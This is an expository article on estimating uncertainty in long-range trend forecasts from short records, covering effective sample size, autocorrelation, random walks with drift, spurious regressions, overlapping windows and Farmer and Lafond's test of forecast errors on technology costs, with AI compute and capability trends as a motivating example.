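# Uncertainty in Long-Range Forecasts from Trends with Few Historical Eras

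## What does a long record tell us about a distant date?

Long-range trend forecasting estimates a quantity's value years or decades ahead from its past values. Müller and Watson's *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (2016) gives the example of the US Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts productivity and economic growth over 75 years to help gauge whether the Social Security trust fund will stay solvent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how the research organisations Epoch AI and METR track AI models' capabilities and the computing power that goes into them, then extend the trends. The range around a central forecast of this sort is harder to estimate than the forecast itself, which takes little more than extending a line.

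The number of data points is a poor guide to that range. A series with one reading a day for 60 years has about 22,000 points, but it contains only two separate 30-year periods from which to judge how far the quantity can move in that time. It also contains thousands of overlapping 30-year stretches, but two that start a day apart share all but one day at either end, so they are nearly the same observation.

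Müller and Watson's *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series* (2019) examines this problem in US data on output, consumption and productivity. The quarterly series have 285 observations over 71 years, but they contain just seven decades and fewer than three separate 25-year periods. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would estimate a given quantity as precisely as the correlated series does. It is therefore small for questions about periods of a decade or more, although the same 285 quarters hold plenty of information about how growth varies from one quarter to the next.

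### Growth on a logarithmic scale

Quantities that grow by multiplication are easier to handle as logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that equals it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. One unit on this scale is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude. If a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, and its graph on this scale is a straight line. That yearly rise serves as the growth rate. It also gives the doubling time, the time that the quantity takes to double:

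doubling time in years = log₁₀ 2 / yearly rise ≈ 0.301 / yearly rise

A hypothetical series has 12 yearly changes in the base-10 logarithm of some quantity. The changes average 0.6, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.3. In an average year the quantity about quadruples, so its doubling time is six months. It doubles in a year one standard deviation below the average and grows eightfold in a year one standard deviation above. The target date is ten years after the last observation. Ten years at 0.6 a year is 6 orders of magnitude, so the central forecast is a millionfold rise.

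Over ten years, a small error in the growth rate produces a large error in the forecast. If growth averages 0.5 orders of magnitude per year instead of the predicted 0.6, the quantity rises a hundred thousandfold instead of a millionfold, and the forecast is ten times too high.

### Forecast horizon and record length

The forecast horizon, h, is the time between the last observation and the date being forecast. The record length, T, is the time the historical series covers. Whether a forecast is long-range depends more on the ratio h/T than on h alone. A forecast for next month from 60 years of data has a ratio of about 0.001. Müller and Watson (2016) use data from 1947 to 2014 to forecast 32 years ahead, a ratio of about 0.5, which they count as a long-horizon problem. With the same data, the Budget Office's 75-year horizon would give a ratio of 1.1, so the forecast period would be longer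 than the record.

For the imaginary series the ratio is 10/12, or 0.83. Its 12 years are too few to contain two separate ten-year periods, so we can't measure directly how much growth varies from one decade to another. Any interval for the target date must depend on an assumption about how yearly growth adds up over a decade.

### Autocorrelation, persistence and eras

Another year of data adds less to a record the more closely it repeats the year before. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, measures this repetition. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, estimated the carry-over from one year to the next for ten economic variables in up to 18 countries, mostly from the 1870s to 2020. The median estimate was 0.10 for growth in labour productivity and 0.24 for growth in GDP per head, so each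 year in those series provides mostly new information. The median was 0.81 for population growth. For long-term interest rates it was 1.00, so an extra year largely repeats the previous year's figure.

Persistence, a related idea, is how slowly a departure from the average growth rate fades, anywhere from at once to never. Suppose that in the latest year the imaginary series grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude instead of 0.6. If departures fade at once, the quantity keeps the extra 0.3 but growth returns to 0.6. Its logarithm then follows a random walk with drift, meaning that each period it moves by a fixed average step plus a shock whose effect is permanent. If the departure never fades, growth stays near 0.9, and ten years bring 9 orders of magnitude, a billionfold rise, compared with a millionfold rise if it fades at once. If departures fade gradually, good years come in runs and so do bad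 ones, so they cancel out less than independent years would. The uncertainty of a long average then depends on the long-run variance, which is the variance of the yearly changes plus the effect of all their autocorrelations.

Growth can also change in steps. An era, or regime, is a stretch of the record over which one growth rate describes the series, and a break is the point where one era ends and the next begins. A record with three eras contains two breaks, however many data points it has, so a forecast of growth after the next break has three past growth rates to draw on. AI training compute is an example, since its growth has changed pace only a few times. In a short record it can also be hard to tell a break from a slow drift in the growth rate, though the two lead to quite different forecasts for a date ten years away.

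### Intervals for a growth rate and for a future value

Müller and Watson (2015), in *Low-Frequency Econometrics*, find that US GDP per head grew by an average of 1.94% a year between 1947 and 2014. Assuming that departures from the average die out fairly quickly, they give a 90% confidence interval of 1.43% to 2.45% for the underlying average rate. Growth over the next decade could easily fall outside this interval without the interval being wrong, because booms and slumps will also affect growth in that decade.

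A range for the next decade's growth is a prediction interval, which is meant to contain a future value with a stated probability. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, prefers to distinguish this from a confidence interval, which usually concerns a fixed but unknown parameter, whereas a future value is still random when the forecast is made. The distinction matters more as the record gets longer. With more years of stable growth, a confidence interval for the growth rate shrinks towards a single point, but a prediction interval stops shrinking well before that, because even a forecaster who knew for certain that the imaginary series grows by 0.6 a year on average would still face ten years of unknown shocks.

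Converting a prediction interval from logarithms back to ordinary numbers doesn't change its probability. If the range from 2 to 4 has a 95% chance of containing the base-10 logarithm of a future value, then the range from 100 to 10,000 has a 95% chance of containing the value itself, though this range is not symmetric around the central forecast of 1,000. Chatfield notes that an unbiased point forecast of the logarithm, however, generally becomes a biased forecast of the quantity.

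Coverage is the share of a method's intervals that contain the outcome. Lunsford and West measure it by building 68% intervals at past dates, using only the data up to each date, and counting how often the later average falls inside. A correct method has 68% coverage. In practice, coverage is often lower than the interval's stated level. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models, a standard family that gives recent observations the most weight, may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes.

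### Four sources of error

A shortfall like that arises when the forecaster counts some of the uncertainty and leaves out the rest. In the imaginary series there are four sources of error:

- Future shocks will push the ten-year total above or below 6 orders of magnitude even if the average rate really is 0.6 and stays there.
- The estimated growth rate is itself uncertain, since 12 years with this much scatter could easily average 0.6 when the underlying rate is 0.5 or 0.7.
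- The forecaster does not know how persistent departures from the average are, and so cannot tell how far good and bad years will cancel.
- A new era may begin before the target date, with a growth rate that the present era gives little hint of.

R-bloggers gives almost the same list, but with the choice of model instead of persistence. Persistence is one part of that choice, and probably the most important part over long horizons. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, also discusses these sources of error and adds error in measuring the economy's starting state, which carries through the whole forecast.

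The usual textbook formula for a prediction interval accounts for future shocks and treats everything else as known. Chatfield thinks the error in estimated parameters is often small enough to ignore, but makes an exception for samples of fewer than about 50 observations, especially at longer horizons. Twelve yearly changes are far fewer than that. Uncertainty about the model can be far larger than uncertainty about its parameters. Chatfield cites an exercise by the statistician David Draper in which ten econometric models used data up to 1980 to predict the price of oil in 1990. The forecasts often differed widely, and none of the models' intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total uncertainty was uncertainty about the future given the model, which is normally the only kind analysts count. This is a single case, and oil prices are notoriously hard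 to predict, but the proportion is a reason to distrust a narrow interval from one well-fitting model.

### Why more frequent readings add little

Measuring the imaginary quantity more often would barely improve the estimate of its growth rate, even though 12 years of daily readings would give more than 4,000 points. The average yearly change is the total rise divided by the number of years, here 7.2 orders of magnitude over 12 years. Daily data would have the same first and last points as yearly data, so they would give the same average. The readings in between cancel out, because whatever each one adds to the change before it, it takes away from the change after it.

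Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that if share prices have a constant average return and independent shocks, the accuracy of the estimated average depends on the length of the record, not on the number of observations within it. Merton had 52 years of US stock returns, with a standard deviation of about 20% a year. The estimated average annual return therefore has a typical error of nearly 3 percentage points, whether it is calculated from daily or annual returns.

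More frequent readings do sharpen the estimate of how large the shocks are. Merton calculates that the error in an estimate of their variance is about nineteen times larger with annual data than with daily data over the same years. This improvement might be what matters for a forecast of next week. But even a forecaster who knew the variance of future shocks exactly would not know which shocks will occur. Inferring the swings of a decade from the swings of a day is also risky. Müller and Watson warn in their 2019 chapter that this works if short-run and long-run variation are closely connected, and can mislead badly if they are not. They discard the fast movements instead. In the 2015 paper they reduce 272 quarterly observations to 12 slow-moving averages, which capture swings longer than about 11 years, and treat the result as a small-sample problem.

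Extra readings help with the growth rate only when each reading is inaccurate. Several measurements near the start of the record and several near the end then fix those two levels better than one at each end would. This requires the measurements' errors to be independent, and in AI they may well share a source. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress and found that 52 came from a single programme, METR's measurements of the task time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time). Those 52 results rest on one collection of tasks and one way of judging them, so Costa does not accept them as 52 independent replications. A flaw in the tasks could shift many of them together. By Costa's measure of concentration, the 71 results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer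 than two equally represented sources, though they come from 16.

The number of years a record covers also limits how well we can measure persistence. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller studied tests for distinguishing a random walk from a series that returns to its average. They held the span of the data fixed and varied the number of observations within it. Over a substantial range of cases, the power of two standard tests depended more on the span than on the number of observations. This is fairly intuitive, because finding out whether a departure from the average fades over ten years requires ten years of data, and preferably several such periods.

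Daily readings may help to date a past break to the month, but they don't increase the number of breaks in the record. Merton's stock returns show how much one unusual stretch can affect an estimate. Leaving out the turbulent years from 1930 to 1934, four years of the 52, lowers the average annual standard deviation from 20.4% to 16.6%. Estimating the chance of a similar stretch in the next decade requires knowing how often such stretches occur, and the record has only one example, whether prices are monthly or daily.

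## How many independent observations does a series contain?

If the 12 yearly changes in the imaginary series are autocorrelated, their average is less certain than an average of 12 unrelated values. To find out how much less, we need the variance of the average, which is the square of its standard deviation.

Suppose a series has n yearly values, each with variance σ², and let ρₖ be the correlation between values k years apart. The variance of their sum is the n separate variances added together, plus twice the covariance of every pair. If the values are independent, the pairs contribute nothing, and the average has variance σ²/n. In a correlated series, each pair k years apart has covariance ρₖσ², and there are n − k such pairs. Adding them in gives

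variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ]

where the sum Σ runs over every gap k from 1 to n − 1. An average of independent values would have this same variance if their number were

effective sample size = n / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ]

Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, traces the first formula to papers from as early as 1935 and lists ten other names for the effective sample size, many of them from meteorology. The statisticians Bayley and Hammersley published a fuller theory in 1946. Their exact results are correct, but Zięba points out that their simplified formulas are wrong because of a factor-of-two error.

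The effective sample size is n when a series has no autocorrelation, and it falls toward 1 as all the correlations approach 1. Smoothing a series also lowers it. Sixty values of a five-year moving average of independent data have an effective sample size of about 12, because each value shares four of its five years with the one before. Negative correlations raise the effective sample size above n, because high and low years then offset each other more reliably than they would in independent data.

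### The first-order autoregressive case

In a first-order autoregression, the simplest common model of persistence, each year's departure from the average is a fixed fraction ρ of the previous year's departure plus a new shock. The correlation between values k years apart is then ρ multiplied by itself k times, or ρᵏ. If the record is long compared with the time these correlations take to fade, we can ignore the weights 1 − k/n and add up ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …, which comes to ρ/(1 − ρ). The formula reduces to

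effective sample size ≈ n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

If the correlation between consecutive years (ρ) is 0.9, 100 years of data are equivalent to about 5 independent years. By Lunsford and West's median estimates of this correlation, a century of data on labour productivity growth is equivalent to about 82 independent years, and a century of data on population growth to only about 10.

If ρ is 0.5 in the imaginary series, its 12 yearly changes are equivalent to 4 independent ones. With the weights put back, the answer is 4.5, but 4 is more cautious and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about ρ. The standard error of the average growth rate, meaning the typical size of its error, rises from 0.3/√12, or 0.09, to 0.3/√4, or 0.15. The range within one standard error of 0.6 is now 0.45 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, so the doubling time could easily be eight months or less than five.

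Even 0.15 is slightly too small, because the standard deviation of 0.3 is itself an underestimate. A run of good years raises the sample average, so those years look less unusual than they were. Zięba's correction for this multiplies the variance by 1.22 here, which raises the standard deviation to 0.33 and the standard error of the growth rate to about 0.17. More frequent readings would hardly help, since even continuous readings over the same 12 years would raise the effective sample size only from 4 to about 4.2, by another of Zięba's formulas.

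Adjusting the variance is often easier than adjusting the sample size. The long-run variance is the ordinary variance multiplied by 1 + 2 Σ ρₖ, summed over all gaps. In the imaginary series this multiplier is 3, so the long-run variance is 0.27 and its square root is 0.52. Over long periods, the average growth rate varies about as much as if the years were independent with a standard deviation of 0.52. This applies to future averages as well as past ones. Lunsford and West's *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024) compares a model of independent years with one that allows short-lived persistence. Both give the same central forecast, but the second replaces the ordinary variance with the long-run variance and also allows for uncertainty about the long-run variance. With ρ at 0.5, the change of variance alone makes an interval about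 1.7 times as wide.

### One series, several counts

The effective sample size depends on what we want to estimate. The figures above are for an average. Suppose we instead fit a line to the 12 yearly changes to see whether growth is speeding up. At ρ = 0.5, the 12 changes are worth about 5.8 independent observations for estimating the slope, compared with 4.5 for the average. Both figures come from the full calculation over pairs of years, with the pairs weighted for the slope as they are in the fitted line. A slow swing that lifts most of the years together distorts the average, but it partly cancels when we compare late years with early ones.

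For estimating the variance of the yearly changes, the series contains about 7.5 independent observations. The formula for a variance uses the squares of the autocorrelations, which fade much faster than the autocorrelations themselves (0.25, 0.06 and so on, instead of 0.5, 0.25 and so on). So we know the size of the year-to-year swings better than we know the average yearly change. Since squares are never negative, autocorrelation of either sign lowers the count for the variance.

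A correlation between two series requires another formula for the number of independent observations. climpred, a software package for checking climate forecasts, uses n(1 − ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 + ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the year-to-year autocorrelations of the two series. For two 12-year series that both have an autocorrelation of 0.5, this gives 7.2 independent observations. If either series has no autocorrelation, the formula gives the full 12, however persistent the other is.

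In *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, Zwiers and von Storch (1993) follow Thiébaux and Zwiers (1984) in concluding that no effective sample size is the number of independent observations in an absolute sense. A forecaster who quotes one should say which estimate it is for. Using the effective sample size for a variance would make the imaginary growth rate look considerably better known than it is.

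### Long memory and random walks

In a first-order autoregression, the correlations shrink by the same proportion each year, so their sum approaches a finite value and the effective sample size grows in proportion to n. In a series with long memory, the correlations fade so slowly that their sum keeps growing as the record gets longer. The strength of long memory is measured by a parameter d, which is 0 for short memory and must be below 0.5 for the series to have a stable variance. The way averages scale in Lunsford and West's appendix implies that the effective sample size grows in proportion to n^(1−2d). At d = 0.3, a record ten times as long has only 2.5 times the effective sample size, and doubling the record adds about a third. The long-run variance of a long-memory series is infinite, so any finite estimate will be too low.

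A random walk is a more extreme case because its level never settles around an average, so there is no mean for the data to estimate. The average of its first n values becomes less certain as n grows, with a variance of roughly n/3 times that of a single yearly shock. Zięba warns that the method fails for such series, and gives the difference between the times shown by two atomic clocks as a physical example. Software can still calculate an effective sample size from the autocorrelations of a random walk's levels, but the result is meaningless.

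The yearly changes of a random walk are independent, so the solution is to analyze changes instead of levels. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, explain why this helps with smooth economic series more generally. If we have 20 values of such a series, the 21st adds very little information because it is so close to the 20th. The change between them is almost unrelated to earlier changes, so nearly all of it is new information.

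If the logarithm of a quantity follows a random walk with drift, the natural estimate of the drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm, which depends only on the first and last levels. Ignoring the levels in between loses no precision when the yearly changes are independent and have equal variance, because no other weighting of the changes gives a more precise unbiased estimate.

### Why a fitted line looks too precise

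Many forecasters instead fit a straight line through all the levels and use its slope as the growth rate. If the series is a random walk with drift, the slope is a reasonable estimate, but its reported standard error is far too small.

The imaginary series has 13 yearly levels, including the first. Suppose its changes are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimate from the two end points then has a standard error of 0.087. The slope of the fitted line has a slightly larger standard error, 0.092, because it gives more weight to changes in the middle of the record than to those near the ends. However, the usual regression formula would typically give about 0.022, a quarter of the true figure. It assumes that the 13 departures from the line are independent, but in a random walk each shock carries over in full to every later level. The error is understated more in longer records,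 by a factor of more than 8 with 50 yearly changes.

Granger and Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. A standard test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about 5% of such pairs, but it found one in about three-quarters of them. The reported standard errors were too small by a factor of about 5.6, so an estimate would have had to be about 11 reported standard errors from zero to count as significant, not the usual 2. Econometricians call such a result a spurious regression. When Granger and Newbold used the step-to-step changes in the same kind of series, the test found a false relationship 8% of the time.

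The second series can be time itself. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) found that a straight line fitted to a random walk with no drift accounts for about 44% of its variation on average, whatever the length of the record, and that conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend. They had already shown, in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981), that departures from such a line seem to follow a cycle lasting about 0.83 of the record, or ten years in a 12-year record. A forecaster who sees the latest value below the line might then predict a rebound, even though a random walk has no tendency to return to the line.

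In an example with real data, Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series* regresses attendance at American League baseball games on US GDP per head, and GDP accounts for 94% of the variation in attendance. When the regression uses yearly changes instead, GDP accounts for 0.5% of the variation.

Fitting a line can still be appropriate. If departures from the trend disappear within a year or so, the regression formula is about right, and fitting a line makes better use of the data than using only the two end points. But a close fit over 12 years is poor evidence that departures disappear that quickly, because a random walk with drift often stays close to a straight line for that long.

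### Overlapping windows

To forecast growth over the next ten years, it seems natural to look at growth over past ten-year periods. A century of yearly data contains only ten separate decades, but 91 ten-year periods if we move the window forward one year at a time. The average growth rates over these overlapping periods look like a decent sample.

The 91 overlapping ten-year averages in a 100-year series are not independent, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten years. Even if the yearly values are independent, neighbouring averages have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation only reaches zero once the windows start ten years apart. By the effective sample size formula, the 91 averages are equivalent to about 9 independent observations, which is no better than using the 10 separate decades.

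The imaginary series has only three ten-year windows, and the first and last share eight years. If its years are independent, the averages for those two windows will typically differ by about 0.06, compared with 0.13 for two separate decades. The spread of the rolling averages is therefore a poor guide to how much growth varies from one decade to the next.

Intervals built from this spread are too narrow in simulations as well. Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, tested two simple methods that other researchers had proposed in 2010 for forecasting an average over a long period. One uses an estimate of the long-run variance, and the other uses the range of past rolling averages. The intervals narrowed too quickly as the forecast horizon grew, and when the simulated series had long memory, coverage fell to half the stated level. Chudý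 and colleagues raised coverage by 20 percentage points, partly by resampling the record to generate artificial histories, but it could still fall short of the stated level.

Two standard corrections keep all the overlapping windows and enlarge the standard error. Both estimate the long-run variance by adding up the covariances between windows one year apart, two years apart and so on. The Hansen–Hodrick correction gives every gap equal weight and stops where the windows no longer overlap. Its estimate can be negative, which a true variance cannot be. The Newey–West correction prevents that by giving wider gaps steadily less weight. When the windows are short and the record is long, both work reasonably well.

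With long windows, both corrections tend to give standard errors that are too small. Newey–West's declining weights leave out part of the covariance created by the overlap. For ten-year windows of independent years, with weights that reach zero at a gap of ten years, the correction recovers only 67% of the true long-run variance, even if we know every covariance exactly.

In practice we have to estimate the covariances from the same record, measuring departures from its own average. Those departures always add up to zero, so the estimated variance and covariances also add up to zero when summed over every possible gap in both directions, whatever the data. A correction that uses only a few of the possible gaps can avoid most of this effect, but a correction for long windows has to use a large share of them, which pushes the estimated standard error towards zero. The three rolling averages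 of the imaginary series are an extreme case. They are only one or two years apart, and the Hansen–Hodrick correction includes both gaps, so the resulting standard error is exactly zero.

Research on share prices shows how overlap can make weak evidence look strong. Many economists believed that the dividend yield (dividends as a share of the share price) predicts stock returns much better over several years than over one month. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, quote a standard textbook in which regressions on this yield explain at most 2% of the variation in monthly returns, but 14% over two years and 26% over four. They calculate that if returns were unpredictable, the estimates for one-year and two-year returns would still be 99% correlated, and those for one-year and five-year returns 94%, so the longer horizons add hardly any independent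 evidence.

This happens because the dividend yield changes slowly and the windows overlap. One unusually good year appears in five different five-year returns, each paired with almost the same dividend yield, so a chance relationship in the one-year regression becomes larger in the five-year one. In simulations with no predictability, the five-year coefficient averaged 4.3 times the one-year coefficient, compared with 4.0 times in actual US data from 1926 to 2004. The apparent growth in predictability is therefore about what chance would produce. Returns may still be predictable, since two newer variables passed when Boudoukh and colleagues tested all the horizons jointly.

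Adding overlapping windows can even make an estimate worse. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020) find in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* that regressions with overlapping windows are more biased than those with separate windows, despite having many more observations.

### Estimating the autocorrelation

Every count so far assumes that the autocorrelation is known, but the forecaster has to estimate it from the same short record. The estimate tends to be too low, again because the sample average follows the data. If growth stays high for most of a 12-year record, the average is high too, so a long departure from the true mean looks like ordinary scatter around a higher mean.

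For a first-order autoregression, a standard approximation is that the estimate of ρ falls below the true value by (1 + 3ρ)/n on average. If the true ρ in the imaginary series is 0.5, the estimate will average about 0.29, which would imply that the 12 years contain 6.6 independent observations instead of 4. The bias is largest when the record is short and the series is persistent, which is also when autocorrelation matters most.

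To measure the consequences, Zwiers and von Storch simulated 1,000 series for each of several lengths and degrees of persistence. They estimated ρ from each series, converted it into an effective sample size, and used that size to test whether the series had a mean of zero. The true mean was always zero, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected that hypothesis about 5% of the time.

| Observations | True ρ | True effective sample size | Average estimate | False rejections |
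|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 8% |
| 15 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 17% |
| 15 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 31% |
| 60 | 0.6 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 8% |
| 240 | 0.9 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 9% |

The 15-observation rows are the closest to the imaginary series. At ρ = 0.6, the estimated effective sample size was nearly twice the true one, and the test produced false rejections more than three times as often as it should. When Zwiers and von Storch used the true effective sample size instead, false rejections fell below 5% for short, persistent series, so the excess came from estimating the sample size. Estimating every autocorrelation separately and using them all in the full formula does even worse, because the errors in so many estimates make the result highly variable.

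A forecaster can correct for the average bias in the estimate of ρ. Lunsford and West do this before they forecast, and switch to a random walk if the corrected ρ reaches 1. In the imaginary series, the correction would turn an estimate of 0.29 back into 0.5. But with 12 observations the estimate also has a standard error of about 0.25, so it could easily come out at 0.04 or 0.54. The correction would turn these into about 0.16 and 0.83, and the 12 years would then contain about 9 independent observations in the first case and about 1 in the second.

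Zwiers and von Storch consider the usual test reliable only when the effective sample size is above about 30. Below that, they suggest starting with a guess that the forecaster is confident does not exceed the true value. This makes it harder to claim precision that the data don't support, but the forecaster has to base the guess on knowledge of the process that produced the data, since the record is too short to supply it.

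## How wide is the interval if the growth rate is stable?

The simplest assumption about how yearly growth adds up over a decade is that the logarithm of the quantity follows a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed step, called the drift, plus an independent shock with variance σ². In this model, the drift stays the same from the start of the record to the target date.

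The forecaster doesn't know the drift, so the natural forecast takes the average of the T past changes and adds it to the latest level h times. The outcome then differs from the forecast by

forecast error = sum of the h future shocks − h × error in the estimated drift

Variances of independent quantities add, so the future shocks have a combined variance of hσ². The estimated drift is an average of T independent changes, so its error has variance σ²/T. Multiplying that error by h multiplies its variance by h², which gives h²σ²/T. Future shocks are independent of the past shocks that caused the error in the drift, so these two variances add as well:

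variance of the forecast error = σ²(h + h²/T)

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, credit an earlier version of this result to Sampson (1991). They note that Sampson also found the squared term when forecasting from a fitted trend line, so fitting a line does not avoid it. Lunsford and West apply the same formula to average growth over the forecast period, where it becomes σ²(1/h + 1/T).

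### Future shocks and the error in the drift

Future shocks partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the forecast horizon h. An error in the drift has a larger effect over long horizons because it is repeated every period, so the total grows in proportion to h.

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record (h = T), and the error in the drift is larger at longer horizons. The error in the drift accounts for about 0.1% of the variance in a forecast for next month from 60 years of data, 45% for the imaginary series, and 52% for a 75-year forecast from 68 years of data.

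The table applies the formula to the imaginary series at several forecast horizons, in orders of magnitude.

| Forecast horizon (years) | Variance from future shocks | Variance from error in the drift | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.31 | ±0.56 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.80 | ±1.43 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.28 | ±2.31 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.47 | ±2.64 |
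| 24 | 2.16 | 4.32 | 2.55 | ±4.57 |

A longer record reduces only the error in the drift. With 24 past changes instead of 12, the ten-year interval would shrink from ±2.31 to about ±1.94, but it could not fall below ±1.56 however long the record was.

### A 90% interval for the imaginary series

For the ten-year forecast, h + h²/T is 10 + 100/12, or 18.3. Multiplying by 0.09, the variance of the yearly changes, gives 1.65. The square root, 1.28 orders of magnitude, is the standard deviation of the forecast error. If the shocks follow a normal distribution and 0.3 is their true standard deviation, a 90% interval extends 1.645 times 1.28 either side of the forecast, or ±2.11 orders of magnitude.

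But 0.3 is an estimate from only 12 changes, and a 90% confidence interval for the true figure runs from about 0.22 to 0.47. Student's t distribution accounts for this uncertainty because it assigns a higher probability to large errors than the normal distribution does. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which are 11 here, one fewer than the number of changes, because the average is estimated from the same data. The multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.796, and the interval widens to ±2.31.

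The quantity should therefore rise by between 3.7 and 8.3 orders of magnitude over the decade, or from 5,000-fold to 200-million-fold. The average doubling time could be anywhere from a little over four months to ten months.

A forecaster who treats both the drift and the standard deviation as known gets ±1.56, or 28,000-fold to 36-million-fold. This narrower interval would contain the outcome only about 75% of the time, even if the series really were a random walk with constant drift. Software can make this choice without the user noticing. According to R-bloggers, one standard function for this model in the statistical language R ignores the uncertainty in the drift, and another includes it. For the imaginary series, the first would give a standard deviation of about 0.95 and the second 1.28.

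### Allowing for autocorrelation

Autocorrelation enlarges both terms of the formula. When the record is long and the forecast date is distant, replacing σ² with the long-run variance accounts for both increases.

A correlation of 0.5 between consecutive years triples the variance of the ten-year forecast error, from 1.65 to 4.95, and raises its standard deviation from 1.28 to about 2.2. The tripling is a large-sample approximation. Summing the covariances for 12 past and 10 future years gives a forecast error standard deviation of about 2.0, or about 2.2 after correcting the standard deviation of 0.3 for autocorrelation.

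If we keep the multiplier for 11 degrees of freedom, the 90% interval is ±4.0 orders of magnitude, or from a hundredfold to a ten-billionfold increase. Even this is probably too narrow, because 12 correlated changes provide less information about the size of the shocks than 12 independent ones. The assumption about persistence alone widens the interval by more than 70%, and 12 years of data can barely test it.

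### Testing the formula on technology costs

Many short series together might show whether the formula works, even though a single one can't. Farmer and Lafond collected the unit costs of 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. The technologies range from transistors and solar modules to beer and industrial chemicals, and many of the records have only 15 or 20 yearly values.

They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate and dropped 13 others, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They based this selection on each technology's full record, including years that the test would later treat as the future. The selection could therefore have removed technologies whose costs fell for a while and then stopped, which would make trends look more dependable than they seemed at the time.

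The test used hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date that use only the data up to that date. For every possible starting year, Farmer and Lafond averaged the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost and extended that average as far as the record allowed. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and most of their analysis uses the 6,391 that reached no more than 20 years ahead. Forecasting 20 years from five changes gives an h/T of 4, so the test includes forecasts that reach much further relative to their data than the one for the imaginary series.

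Combining these forecasts requires a common scale, because some costs are far more volatile than others. The formula gives a ten-year forecast from five changes a typical error of about 12% for the cost of milk but a factor of 3.7 for transistors. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the standard deviation of the five changes behind it and by the square root of h + h²/T. If the formula is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same Student's t distribution for every technology and forecast horizon.

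The forecasts overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. The number of forecasts from a series grows roughly with the square of its length, so the 79-year record for milk accounts for a third of the 8,212 forecasts and a fifth of the 6,391. Only 26 of the 53 technologies have records long enough for a ten-year forecast, and only nine for a 20-year forecast. The overall pattern did not change when Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight or dropped half of them at random. To allow for the overlap, they also simulated thousands of artificial data sets with the same structure and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

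### How well the formula fitted

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value, so a typical error was about 1.4 times as large as predicted. The simulations ruled out chance as the explanation for this gap.

Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation. In their corrected model, each yearly change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock as well as a new shock. This makes consecutive changes correlated, but not changes two or more years apart. For long records and distant dates, the variance of the forecast error is larger by a factor of

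(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

They used one value of θ for all 53 technologies because the individual series are too short to give reliable estimates. With θ at 0.63, the factor is 1.9. The predicted errors then matched the real ones well from 1 to 20 years ahead, although at one and two years the real errors were near the upper limit of the simulated range. Applying their full formula with this θ to the imaginary series widens its interval from ±2.3 to about ±3.1.

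This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the same errors. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was only about 0.25. That value predicted errors that were too small, and they rejected it when they tested the overall error distribution. Some of the gap is expected, because short records make autocorrelation look weaker than it is. But the higher θ may also reflect something else, such as growth rates that change over time, and Farmer and Lafond say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. Still, a single value of θ could easily have failed to fit all 20 forecast horizons. This kind of autocorrelation can at most double the variance, so no value would have fit if the errors had been much larger.

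Costs also fell slightly more slowly than predicted in forecasts made more than 11 years ahead. Few technologies have records long enough to test this, so it may not be a general pattern.

Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes used from 4 to 16, roughly as the formula predicts for a constant drift. This is the best evidence for stable growth rates, because if the rates had shifted often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test more than 16 changes.

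Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar modules, using 33 yearly changes with an average fall of about 10% and a standard deviation of about 15%. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the chance would be about 1.3%. The textbook interval, which also treats the drift as known, would put it at 0.3%, less than a tenth of their estimate.

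### Experience curves

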